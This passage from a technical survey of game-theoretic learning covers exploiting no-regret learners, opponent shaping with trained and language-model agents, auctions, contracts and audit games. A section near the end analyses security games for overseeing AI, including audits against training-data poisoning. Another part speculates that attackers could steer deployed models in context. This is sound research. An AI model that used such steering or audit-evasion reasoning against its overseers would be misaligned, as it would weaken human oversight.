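Over 1,000 rounds, the planner can do better by playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. In the first half, the learner plays Left and the planner earns nothing. By the end of that half, Left would have earned the learner a total of 50, Right 0 and Mid −500. Once the planner switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round and falls behind Right after 50 rounds. Mid gains 1 a round but starts so far behind that it catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the planner earns 2 in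 each, averaging 0.9 per round over the whole game. A learner using multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 switches more gradually, so the planner averages about 0.73.

A learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far earns 0 in this game. No fixed action would have earned it more, so its ordinary regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned that much more by playing Mid every time it played Right.

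Deng and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can always find the best plan against a mean-based learner. Such a plan pushes the learner's running totals along the path most profitable for the planner. Avoiding swap regret makes a learner harder to exploit, but it can also help the planner discover its best commitment faster. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which this discovery takes only polynomially many rounds against any learner without swap regret, but exponentially many against a mean-based one.

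### Attackers who forecast

An attacker might try to predict the coverage instead of keeping a running total for each target. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, assume that the attacker best-responds to its forecasts and that these are *calibrated*. Suppose an attacker strikes B on 100 days, having predicted on average that the guard would be at A with probability 0.8. Its forecasts are calibrated if the guard's actual probability of being at A also averaged about 0.8 over those days, and if the predicted and actual averages also roughly match over the days on which it strikes A.

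This requirement is mild, since it doesn't specify how the attacker makes its forecasts and allows any single forecast to be badly wrong. Yet it fixes the defender's best long-run average payoff at exactly the Stackelberg value. The defender cannot get more because, as with swap regret, the average coverage on the days when the attacker strikes a given target is close to a coverage that makes this target a best response.

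The defender can also get that much without knowing the attacker's payoffs. It holds each trial coverage for many rounds, until the attacker's forecasts are close to it, and treats the attacker's usual response as the answer to a query like those in the previous section. It then settles on a good coverage well inside one best-response region, where small forecasting errors do not change the attacker's choice.

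However, the guaranteed convergence is slow. In Haghtalab and colleagues' guarantee for a finite number of rounds $T$, part of the shortfall shrinks only about as fast as $T^{-1/14}$, so halving that part takes about 16,000 times as many rounds. They show that the defender can converge faster if the attacker's forecasts are calibrated over every stretch of play and not only over the whole.

### Lying to one's own agent

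People increasingly let learning software make repeated decisions for them, such as how much to bid for advertising space. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can gain by giving such software a goal that differs from their own.

When both players in the earlier commitment game use no-regret agents and the leader reports its payoffs truthfully, its agent learns to play a and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead tells its agent that b gives a payoff of 4 against c, when the true payoff is 0, action a no longer dominates b in the game the agents are playing. Their strategies may keep cycling, but on average the leader's agent plays a half the time and the follower's agent plays c a quarter of the time. The leader's true payoff is then 2. If it claims 20 instead of 4, it gets 2.4. In effect, the lie lets the leader commit through an agent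 that would otherwise have learned to abandon the commitment. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action can profit by lying whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium, provided that it can misreport freely enough.

If all players lie to their own agents, they may all end up worse off than if they had all told the truth. In one example, two firms with production costs of 1/2 each earn 1/36 each if both report their costs truthfully. If only one firm lies and reports a cost of 3/8, it earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent produces less. But if each firm lies in the way that is best for it given the other's report, both report 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

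In the two-target game, the defender gains nothing by misreporting its payoffs to its own agent. As long as the attacker's agent has the attacker's true payoffs, average coverage of A settles at 2/3, where the defender loses 2 whichever target the attacker strikes.

### Shaping with trained policies

The planners described so far worked out their plans by hand. *Opponent shaping* trains a policy, usually a neural network, to influence how the other side learns. In LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, an agent does this by accounting for the opponent's next learning step when it updates its own policy.

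The commitment game shows the idea. Let $p$ be the leader's probability of playing a and $r$ the follower's probability of playing d. The leader earns $p + 2r$ on average. A naive leader sees that its payoff rises with $p$ and keeps raising it. But a follower who adjusts $r$ in the direction that improves its own payoff will move to $r + s(1-2p)$, where $s$ is its step size. A leader who takes this step into account maximises

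$$p + 2r + 2s(1-2p),$$

which rises with $p$ at the rate $1 - 4s$. It therefore lowers $p$ if $s$ is above 1/4. Against a slower follower, it still raises $p$ like the naive leader, because one step of the follower's learning is worth too little. If the leader looked ten steps ahead, the rate would be $1 - 40s$, and lowering $p$ would pay against any follower with a step size above 0.025.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, count this short horizon among LOLA's main weaknesses. LOLA also needs the opponent's learning rule, and it relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from play. Its best-known success came in the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player gains in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary independent learners end up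 defecting, but two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move.

M-FOS, published in 2022 by Chris Lu, Timon Willi, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Jakob Foerster, does not need to know the opponent's learning rule. It treats a whole episode of play as one move in a larger game. Between episodes, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode. M-FOS is trained by ordinary trial and error on its total payoff over many episodes, which rewards choices that steer the opponent's learning toward higher payoffs for M-FOS. It did better than LOLA-based agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but its two-level design was hard to scale.

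Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The opponent updated its weights after every 20 rounds, and the shaper updated its own only after five such episodes. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes. Average payoffs per round after training were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
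|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Stag hunt, the only game in the table where both sides gained, rewards players for coordinating on a risky joint action. The matching pennies result is the most informative for security because the game is zero-sum and has the same structure as guarding two targets of equal value. A no-regret learner cannot keep losing at this game, since playing one of its two actions every round would at least break even. The opponent lost almost every round, so its training method had not made it a no-regret learner.

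### Steering within an episode

In that experiment the opponent learned by changing its weights, whereas deployed language models usually adapt only through the prompt. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether an opponent can exploit this kind of adaptation, but its agents were small sequence models playing 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, not language models.

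Researchers first trained an agent against randomly drawn simple strategies. It learned to identify the strategy it was facing within an episode and respond well. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by making cooperation its best option while keeping an unfair share of the gains. An agent whose weights never change can therefore still be open to steering, because it adapts within an episode. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained against a mixture of simple strategies and other learners also ended up cooperating, but they went back to defecting when told at the start whom they were facing.

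An attacker who could run many practice games against a copy of a deployed model might learn to steer it in the same way. This is still a conjecture for language models, but they do adapt to opponents. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), researchers replaced the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the models changed their play in response.

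### Does a pre-trained agent have a stable learning rule?

The results above require an opponent that keeps learning in the same way, not just one that adapts. To secure the Stackelberg value, the planner needs an opponent with low regret. The plan for exceeding that value works on opponents that choose actions by their total past payoffs. A trained shaper needs an opponent that learns like the one it trained against.

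GPT-4 and other models of its time met these conditions only in part. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave models the history of past losses and asked them for a policy for the next round. Average regret fell over time in most tests. The models' explanations often referred to the sum or average of past results, and they tended to randomise, much as a mean-based algorithm does. But GPT-4 also spotted a regular alternation in the losses, which a learner relying on totals would miss.

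GPT-4's behaviour also depended on how the researchers presented the history. On one sequence, it did better than standard no-regret algorithms when it was given every past loss, and much worse when it was given only the totals. Multiplicative weights would play the same way in both cases. In another test, Park and colleagues first obtained the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other. They could not rule out that the model's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

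Even where average regret fell, it could fall slowly. In 500-round tests with randomly drawn losses, GPT-4o's fitted total regret grew roughly as $T^{0.85}$, compared with about $T^{0.6}$ for a standard algorithm. At those rates, halving the average regret would take GPT-4o about 100 times as many rounds and the standard algorithm about 6 times as many.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still describes regret minimisation as unsolved for off-the-shelf language models, citing earlier experiments, and proposes training models directly on swap regret. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a model which infers its opponent's strategy from the history and plans ahead will eventually play as in a Nash equilibrium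 of the repeated game. Its experiments pitted Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself, so they are weak evidence of how the model would fare against an opponent trained to steer it.

If a model keeps no memory between conversations, the planner has only the rounds in one conversation to steer it. In the commitment game, the regret bound guarantees the leader only about 1.77 per round over 20 rounds, even against multiplicative weights tuned for that length, compared with 2.35 over 10,000 rounds. The operator may also change the prompt or replace the model, and a plan built on the old responses may then fail.

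The leader can check part of this with little effort by holding one mixed strategy for a few hundred rounds and watching the responses. If the leader plays a 42% of the time and the follower still mostly answers with c, the follower is not learning fast enough for the plan to work. It may not be learning at all, in which case the leader should play a, whose payoff is 1 higher than b's against any fixed strategy. If the follower moves to d, the leader has learned how it responds to one steady strategy. A plan like the one with Top and Bottom depends on how the opponent responds to a sudden change, which the leader would have to test separately.

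## Designing incentives and audits

In the games so far, the rules were given and each player chose only how to play. In *mechanism design*, a designer chooses the rules to achieve a certain result, such as selling a painting to whoever values it most, without knowing what the players know or want. These rules, called a *mechanism*, turn the players' actions or reports into outcomes and payments. The designer picks them so that self-interested play leads to the intended result.

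### Truthful mechanisms

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no player can gain by misreporting its private information. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 7, bidding 10 wins the painting for 7, a gain of 3. Bidding 8 or 20 would win at the same price, and bidding 6 would lose the painting. If the highest rival bid is 12, bidding 10 loses and the bidder pays nothing, while bidding 13 wins at a price of 12, a loss of 2. The bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price, so no bid does better than 10, whatever the others bid.

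In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so bidders have a reason to bid less than their value. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The *revelation principle* states that if a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, some incentive-compatible mechanism can achieve it too. This is because the designer can ask the players for their private information and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. In the auction, the designer would take a reported value of 8 and enter a bid of 4. A bidder with a value of 8 could not gain by reporting 6, because the designer would then bid 3, and in equilibrium the bidder cannot gain by bidding 3 instead of 4.

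The revelation principle lets designers search only among truthful mechanisms, but its proof assumes that the players are already at an equilibrium. Even the second-price auction needs bidders who recognise that their best bid is their true value. A bidder who habitually bids 80% of its value would bid 8 for a painting it values at 10 and lose to a rival who bids its true value of 9.

Roger Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) used the revelation principle to find the auction that earns a seller the most. For a single buyer, the answer is a fixed price $p$, chosen to maximise $p$ times the probability that the buyer's value is at least $p$. For several similar buyers, the answer is a second-price auction with a minimum price, provided the distribution of their values meets a mild condition. Myerson assumed that the seller knows how likely each value is, that the buyers' values are independent,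 and that buyers care only about their average gain and play an equilibrium.

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen, in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001), added to mechanism design the requirement that a computer can work out the result quickly. Their main problem was to assign tasks to machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible, when only each machine's owner knows how long it takes on each task. They proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee finishing within a factor smaller than two of the shortest possible time. Under a truthful mechanism, the owners need not predict one another, because honesty is best whatever the others report, but they must still act on that fact.

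### An inspection game

Rules also need enforcing. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation that nobody inspects, loses 30 if an inspector catches it, and gets 0 for complying. An inspection costs the inspector 2 and a missed violation costs 20. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff and then the agent's:

| | Agent violates | Agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −2, −30 | −2, 0 |
| Do not inspect | −20, 10 | 0, 0 |

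No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the agent complies if the inspector always inspects, which makes the inspections wasteful, and violates if the inspector never does, which makes them worthwhile. If the inspector inspects with probability $x$, a violation gains the agent $10(1-x) - 30x = 10 - 40x$ on average, which is zero at $x = 1/4$. If the agent violates with probability $y$, the inspector loses $20y$ on average by skipping an inspection and 2 by inspecting, and these are equal at $y = 1/10$. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore checks 25% of cases, the agent violates in 10%, and the inspector loses an average of 2 per case.

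Doubling the penalty to 60 doesn't reduce violations in equilibrium. The agent's expected payoff from a violation becomes $10 - 70x$, so the inspection rate $x$ drops to one in seven. The agent still violates 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs, and the inspector still loses 2. Cutting the cost of an inspection to 1 would lower the violation rate to 5%.

The inspector does much better by committing to an inspection rate. If it announces 26% and keeps to it, the agent would lose 0.4 on average by violating, so it complies. The inspector then loses only 0.52 per case, and can bring that loss as close to 0.5 as it likes by lowering the rate towards 25%. A harsher penalty now helps the inspector. With a penalty of 60, the rate only has to exceed one in seven, which reduces the inspector's loss to about 0.29 per case. The commitment has to be believable, because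 an inspector whose agents all comply could save money by secretly skipping inspections.

Now suppose the agent violates 30% of the time regardless of the audit rate, as a pre-trained agent might. Announcements and penalties have no effect, and inspections can detect violations but not deter them. Checking 25% of cases costs the inspector 0.5 in inspections and 4.5 in missed violations, for a total of 5, which is ten times the total under deterrence. An unchecked case costs 6 on average and a checked one costs 2, so the inspector should check every case if it can. If the agent's fixed rate were 5%, an unchecked case would cost only 1 on average, and inspections would not be worthwhile.

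Many inspectors probably face a mix of agents who violate out of habit and agents who respond to incentives. If a third of agents are habitual violators who violate 30% of the time, and the inspector can't tell the two groups apart, then checking just over 25% of cases costs about 2 per case, the same as checking all of them. Checking every case costs less only when the share of habitual violators is higher than that.

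### Choosing the penalty

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes a reason not to set the harshest possible penalty, even if harsher penalties allow fewer inspections. It models an organisation such as a hospital, whose staff might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each possible violation and to a penalty $x$ between 0 and 1 for violations that its audits catch. The penalty lowers the hospital's payoff by $ax$ whether or not the hospital ever punishes anyone, because harsh rules make for a fearful workplace. Otherwise, the model is a security game with one guard.

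The same trade-off is easy to calculate in the inspection game. With a penalty of $D$, the inspector has to check a share $10/(10+D)$ of cases to deter violations. If each point of penalty costs it 0.002 per case, the total cost is

$$\frac{20}{10+D} + 0.002\,D,$$

which is lowest at $D = 90$. The inspector then checks 10% of cases at a total cost of 0.38. A penalty of 30 would cost it 0.56, and a penalty of 290 about 0.65.

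With many targets the calculation is harder. The attacker's expected payoff contains the product of the audit probability and the penalty, so the defender can no longer solve one linear program per target. The defender could do so for each fixed penalty, but the best payoff may rise and fall several times as the penalty grows, so a local search over penalties may miss the highest payoff. Blocki and colleagues show that, apart from two special cases that are easy to check separately, in the best solution the defender either makes a target exactly as attractive as the one the attacker strikes or never audits it. That leaves a short list of cases, each with one unknown, which a computer can solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

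*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models several auditors who can each check only some targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff. If only two auditors can check a given set of three targets, the audit probabilities of those targets can add up to at most 2. Using such limits instead of a separate probability for each auditor-target pair made the computation up to 3 times faster for audit games and more than 100 times faster for related security games. Both models assume that the person under audit best-responds, and neither includes the risk of punishing someone innocent.

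### Promising payments

A leader can also promise rewards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the leader needs to commit to both a strategy and a payment. With their payoffs multiplied by three, it looks like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −3, 0 | −3, −6 | −3, 0 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 0, 3 |

The leader picks the row and wants the follower to choose Left when that row is Bottom. Without payments this can't happen, because Right gives the follower more than Left whenever the leader plays Bottom. If the leader always plays Bottom and pays for Left, it has to pay 6 to match Middle, which leaves it with nothing. But the leader can play Top a third of the time, which makes Middle less attractive, and promise to pay 3 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's three actions then gives it 2 on average. If the follower breaks the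 tie in the leader's favour, the leader gets 1 on average, and paying slightly more would make Left strictly best for the follower.

Rewards are a poor substitute for penalties in the inspection game. If the inspector pays a bonus of 1 whenever an inspection finds compliance, the inspection rate needed for deterrence falls only from 25% to 24.4%, while the cost per case rises from 0.50 to 0.73. When everyone complies, the inspector has to pay the bonus in every inspected case but never has to impose the penalty.

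Finding the leader's best commitment becomes NP-hard once there are two followers, even if the leader has only one action and chooses only payments. This assumes that the followers play whichever Nash equilibrium is best for the leader. If the leader can also send private signals to coordinate the followers, linear programming finds the best commitment quickly for any number of players.

### Contracts with an agent that learns

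Sauerberg and Oesterheld's leader can see what the follower did, but an employer often sees only whether a project succeeded. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study this case when the worker is a no-regret learner. In their main example, with all numbers multiplied by six, a success is worth 6 to the employer. The worker can make no effort, which costs nothing and always fails; moderate effort, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time; or full effort, which costs 3 and always succeeds. Paying 2 per success is just enough to get moderate effort, and paying 4 is just enough to get full effort. Either way the employer keeps 2 per round on average, and no fixed contract does better.

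Against a mean-based learner, which favours the action with the highest total payoff so far, the employer can do better by changing the contract halfway. It pays slightly more than 4 per success for 500 rounds and then nothing for another 500. In the first half, the worker makes a full effort and the employer keeps about 2 per round. By the end of that half, full and moderate effort would each have earned the worker a total of about 500. Once the pay stops, full effort loses 3 per round and moderate effort only 1, so the worker switches to moderate effort and continues until the total for moderate effort reaches zero in the last round. The employer gets 3 per round without paying in the second half, so it averages about 2.5 over all 1,000 rounds.

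Guruganesh and colleagues call this a *free-fall* contract. They prove that when the employer pays the worker a share of the project's value, some free-fall contract is the best the employer can do against a mean-based worker. In some problems, the worker also ends up better off than under the best fixed contract. Against a worker without swap regret, the employer gets no more than the best fixed contract would bring.

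The employer also has to know when the relationship will end. In the example, if the employer keeps paying nothing after round 1,000, the worker stops making any effort. By round 1,250 the employer's average has fallen to 2, no better than with a fixed contract, and it continues to fall. Guruganesh and colleagues show more generally that the guaranteed advantage of changing contracts shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

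An inspector gains nothing from the same tactic. Inspecting every case for 100 days would keep a mean-based agent compliant for about 300 more days without inspections, because the agent's total payoff for violating would be −3,000 after the first 100 days and then rise by 10 a day. Over the 400 days, the inspector would still have checked 25% of cases, at an average cost of 0.5.

### Selling to a buyer who learns

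Sellers can take more from mean-based learners than employers can. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a buyer whose value for an item changes from round to round. The value (multiplied here by 100) is 25 half the time, 50 a quarter of the time and 100 a quarter of the time, for an average of 50. By Myerson's result, the seller can earn at most 25 per round from a rational buyer, and a fixed price of 25, 50 or 100 achieves this.

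Suppose instead that the buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate running total for each value. The seller accepts only a high bid or none. A high bid always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 100 for the next 600. The buyer then behaves as follows:

- When its value is 100, it buys throughout, since it never pays more than that.
- When its value is 50, the high bid's total grows by 50 a round in the first half and shrinks by 50 a round in the second, so it buys until the end.
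- When its value is 25, the total grows by 25 a round and then shrinks by 75, so it stops buying after round 800.

The seller earns 100 per round in rounds 601 to 800, and 50 per round on average after that. The total is 40,000, or about 33 per round instead of 25. With more options and careful timing, the seller can get close to 50 per round, the item's entire value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends that result to several mean-based buyers.

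These schemes work only if buyers consider bids above their own value. If the buyer in the example never considers such bids, the seller can still earn about 29 per round by lowering the minimum price over time.

The buyer can protect itself with a better algorithm. In the example, it kept paying 100 for items worth 50 long after it had learned to stop buying those worth 25. Braverman and colleagues construct a learner that also has no regret relative to bidding as it would have with a lower value. Against this learner, the seller can't earn noticeably more in the long run than by charging Myerson's fixed price. The argument is close to the revelation principle. Since the buyer would not have gained by pretending to have a lower value, its average results satisfy the same constraints as a truthful auction. The learning algorithm thus provides the incentive compatibility that Myerson assumed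 of players at equilibrium.

Braverman and colleagues cite data from Bing's advertising auctions in which most bidders' behavior was consistent with no-regret learning. This makes the assumption more plausible, but many algorithms have no regret, and the data don't show that those bidders were open to this kind of exploitation.

### Paying learners to change equilibrium

Payments can also help learners who are stuck in a bad equilibrium. In one version of stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The hunters are in equilibrium when both hunt stag or both hunt hare, but if each expects the other to hunt stag less than three-quarters of the time, they will both go for hare.

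*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) adds a mediator who watches the game and can pay the players. In the stag hunt, the mediator could promise each player 0.1 for every round in which they hunt stag, plus 3 if the other player does not. Hunting stag is then always the better choice, because it pays 4.1 if the other player also hunts stag and 3.1 if not, while hunting hare pays 3. No-regret learners will come to hunt stag almost always, after which the mediator rarely has to pay the 3 and needs only a small reward.

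The mediator's average payment can shrink to zero, but its total budget must grow. If the budget were fixed, a hunter who went after stag alone could use it up, and both hunters could then hunt hare forever without regret. If the mediator sees every player's full strategy, the average payment and the distance from the target after $T$ rounds both shrink at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If it sees only the moves players make in games with several moves, the guaranteed rate is $T^{-1/8}$, and halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds. In that case, the cap on payments in any one round must also grow.

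This mediator has to know the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can learn them from any no-regret learners. The halving search from the section on learning payoffs fails here because a learner's choices still depend on past payments. The mediator instead keeps adjusting its payments to keep the agent's total payoff as low as possible. If action A is worth 3 more to the agent than action B, the payments settle at about 3 more for B on average, which reveals how much the agent prefers A. With private signals, the mediator can do the same for several agents, one at a time. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

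The method would mislead a mediator whose agent isn't learning. If the agent always plays A out of habit, the payment for B rises to the highest amount allowed, and the mediator concludes that the agent has a strong preference for A.

### Training a network to set incentives

Each of these designs took a separate proof. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train neural networks to produce designs automatically, for two-player games with up to 16 actions each. It works like this:

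1. A network called the *mechanism generator* receives a problem, such as the players' costs and what each outcome is worth to the designer, and outputs payments or taxes. These define a new game.
2. A second network, already trained to approximate equilibria, predicts how the players will behave in that game.
3. The program calculates how good this behaviour is for the designer.
4. It then works backwards through the second network, whose weights stay fixed, to find how small changes to the payments would improve the result, and adjusts the generator accordingly.

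The fourth step needs an equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payments. Nash equilibria can appear or vanish abruptly, so Thoma and colleagues use approximate correlated equilibria and the looser *coarse* kind, in which players decide whether to follow the mediator before seeing its recommendation. They select the most random equilibrium from each set.

They tried three tasks. In the first, the generator writes contracts for two agents whose effort the employer can't observe. In the second, it sets taxes that spread jobs more evenly over machines, a relative of Nisan and Ronen's problem. In the third, it constructs a game that has a given equilibrium. Thoma and colleagues scored the designs both with the network's own predictions of behaviour and with a standard solver that computes the equilibrium almost exactly. The percentages give the share of cases in which the design did no harm:

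| Task | Equilibrium | Scored with the network | Scored with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain to the employer | Correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| | Coarse | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |
| Scheduling: reduction in finishing time | Correlated | 0.34 (88%) | 0.10 (57%) |
| | Coarse | 0.21 (99%) | 0.05 (84%) |
| Distance from the given equilibrium | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |

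Even with the solver, the network did much better on the last task than a simple baseline, which scored 0.400. The contracts are less convincing, because under correlated equilibria they left the employer worse off in nearly half of the cases. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may be exploiting errors in the equilibrium network, and that training the two together could help. A local search starting from the generator's contracts raised the average gain from 0.05 to 0.29, so there were often better contracts close to the generated ones.

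The solver's scores also describe an equilibrium rather than the behavior of actual agents. The average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria but can end up anywhere in it, so a contract designed for the most random equilibrium may work badly at another. Agents that don't learn may not reach the set.

### Security games for overseeing AI

The AI oversight proposal by Kim and colleagues combines inspection with security games. The payoffs take the same form as in the airport games, but the targets and the attacker change from stage to stage:

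| Stage | What the defender allocates | Targets | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Audits of human feedback | Samples and the people who label them | Someone who corrupts data on purpose |
| Evaluation | Human and AI reviewers | Fields such as coding, medicine and law | Someone exploiting lightly checked fields, or uncertainty about where failures occur |
| Deployment | AI models of differing reliability | Tasks | Someone sending malicious inputs, or worst-case failure |

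The proposal fits the training stage best, because a person who corrupts labels has something to lose and can respond to the risk of an audit. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that a few hundred corrupted samples can change a model's behaviour. If one person supplies 250 of them, a random audit of 1% of all samples has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If auditors recognise only one bad sample in ten, the chance of catching that person falls to about 22%. Kim and colleagues warn that cheap AI auditors may miss subtle corruption.

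They also argue that planning for an attacker who sees the audit policy is the cautious choice, since a policy that withstands partial leaks should do well in milder conditions. This is often true when the attacker strikes a single target, but someone who corrupts hundreds of samples strikes many at once. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that when an attacker can strike multiple targets, the best commitment against one who observes the policy can be a poor choice against one who can't.

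At the other two stages, there may be no attacker. A model's failures in medicine don't move to coding when reviewers start checking medicine. Treating failure as an attacker gives a worst-case plan, which is safe but can be wasteful. Suppose an unreviewed failure causes a loss of 6 in medicine and 3 in coding, as in the two-target game, and one reviewer can check one field at a time. The worst-case plan is to spend two-thirds of the time on medicine, for an average loss of 2 per failure. If nine in ten failures occur in coding, checking only coding would reduce the average loss to 0.6.

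Kim and colleagues admit that the payoffs will be hard to obtain. During training, someone would have to estimate the harm each corrupted sample causes, even though the data are noisy and annotators may collude. During evaluation, the payoffs should reflect rare disasters more than average error, and it isn't clear what counts as one target because many tasks combine several skills. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests also make different kinds of mistakes, and no existing game model covers them all. Audit games can represent who is able to check what, but not how often each auditor is wrong. In deployment, the range of tasks is open-ended and the risks have to be learned while the system is running.

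Kim and colleagues report no experiments. An organisation could cheaply test the central assumption, that a higher audit rate deters bad work, at the training stage. It would tell one group of annotators that it audits 5% of their work and another that it audits 30%, then audit at those rates. If random audits find the same share of bad labels in both groups, the higher rate isn't deterring anyone, and the organisation should send its auditors where they find the most errors.

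## What happens when both sides learn

Suppose the defender and the attacker both use no-regret algorithms. To see what this implies, count how often each combination of actions occurs over $T$ rounds and call the frequencies $\sigma$. Player $i$'s average regret is then

$$\max_{a}\sum_{s}\sigma(s)\,\bigl[u_i(a,s_{-i})-u_i(s)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is a combination of actions and $s_{-i}$ is the other players' part of it. If this is zero or less for every player, $\sigma$ is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, meaning that no player would have done better on average by taking one fixed action throughout. So when everyone's average regret goes to zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. It may keep moving around within that set.

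Zero-sum games allow a stronger conclusion. Suppose each side's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The defender's average loss is then at most $\varepsilon$ more than it would have been at the best fixed post, where it would have been no more than the value of the game. The attacker would have earned at most $\varepsilon$ more on average by always attacking the best fixed target. So no attack can earn more than $2\varepsilon$ above the value against the defender's average coverage. That average is close to minimax, though the coverage on any particular day may not be.

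### The two-target game, day by day

Suppose both sides run multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, starting from even odds, and each sees the other's probabilities at the end of each day. Let $p$ again be the coverage of A, and let $q$ be the probability of a strike on A. Each day the guard multiplies its odds of standing at A, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{0.1(9q-3)}$, and the attacker multiplies its odds of striking A by $e^{0.1(6-9p)}$. The guard therefore shifts towards A when the probability of a strike there is above one-third, and the attacker shifts away from A when the coverage there is above two-thirds.

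On the second day both probabilities rise from 0.50 to 0.54. By the fifth, coverage has passed 2/3 and the attacker starts to turn away, but the guard keeps moving towards A until day 14. The table shows the turning points after that:

| Day | Coverage of A | Probability of a strike on A | Average coverage so far | Average strike probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
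| 14 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 41 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 51 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 75 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 83 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 96 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The two strategies circle the equilibrium at (2/3, 1/3), and each loop is wider than the last. Coverage of A peaks at 0.89, then 0.96, then 0.99.

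With infinitely small steps, the players would follow one closed loop forever. If we plot the logarithms of the two players' odds, a step of any real size follows a tangent to the loop. The region inside the loop is convex, so the step always leads outwards. Smaller steps slow the drift. Near the equilibrium, each loop is about 87% wider than the previous one at a step size of 0.1 and about 6% wider at 0.01. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, players using multiplicative weights eventually leave any reasonable neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

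The averages settle anyway, because the logarithm of the guard's odds is 0.9 times the running total of $q - 1/3$. After 100 days this logarithm is 4.56, so the average of $q$ is above 1/3 by $4.56/(0.9 \times 100)$, or about 0.05. For the average to stay that far above 1/3, the logarithm would have to keep growing at a steady rate, and the circling prevents this.

### A defender who lives through the days

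Over these 100 days, the defender's expected loss averages 1.97 a day, just under the game's value of 2. It stays above 3 from day 77 to day 81, peaking at 3.63, and is down to 0.74 on day 88. These swings may not matter to someone insuring against many small thefts, but they do matter if one successful strike could close the airport.

A new attacker could also exploit the swings. On day 75 the guard covers A only 15% of the time, because the usual attacker has mostly been striking B. A new attacker who struck A that day would win 5.1 on average. The defender's low regret doesn't protect against this, because regret is calculated from the attacks that have actually happened.

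A defender who can rehearse against a simulated attacker avoids most of this by deploying the average coverage from the rehearsal instead of the latest coverage. After 75 days of rehearsal, the average coverage of A is 0.668, and a defender who deploys it loses at most slightly more than 2 a day against any attacker.

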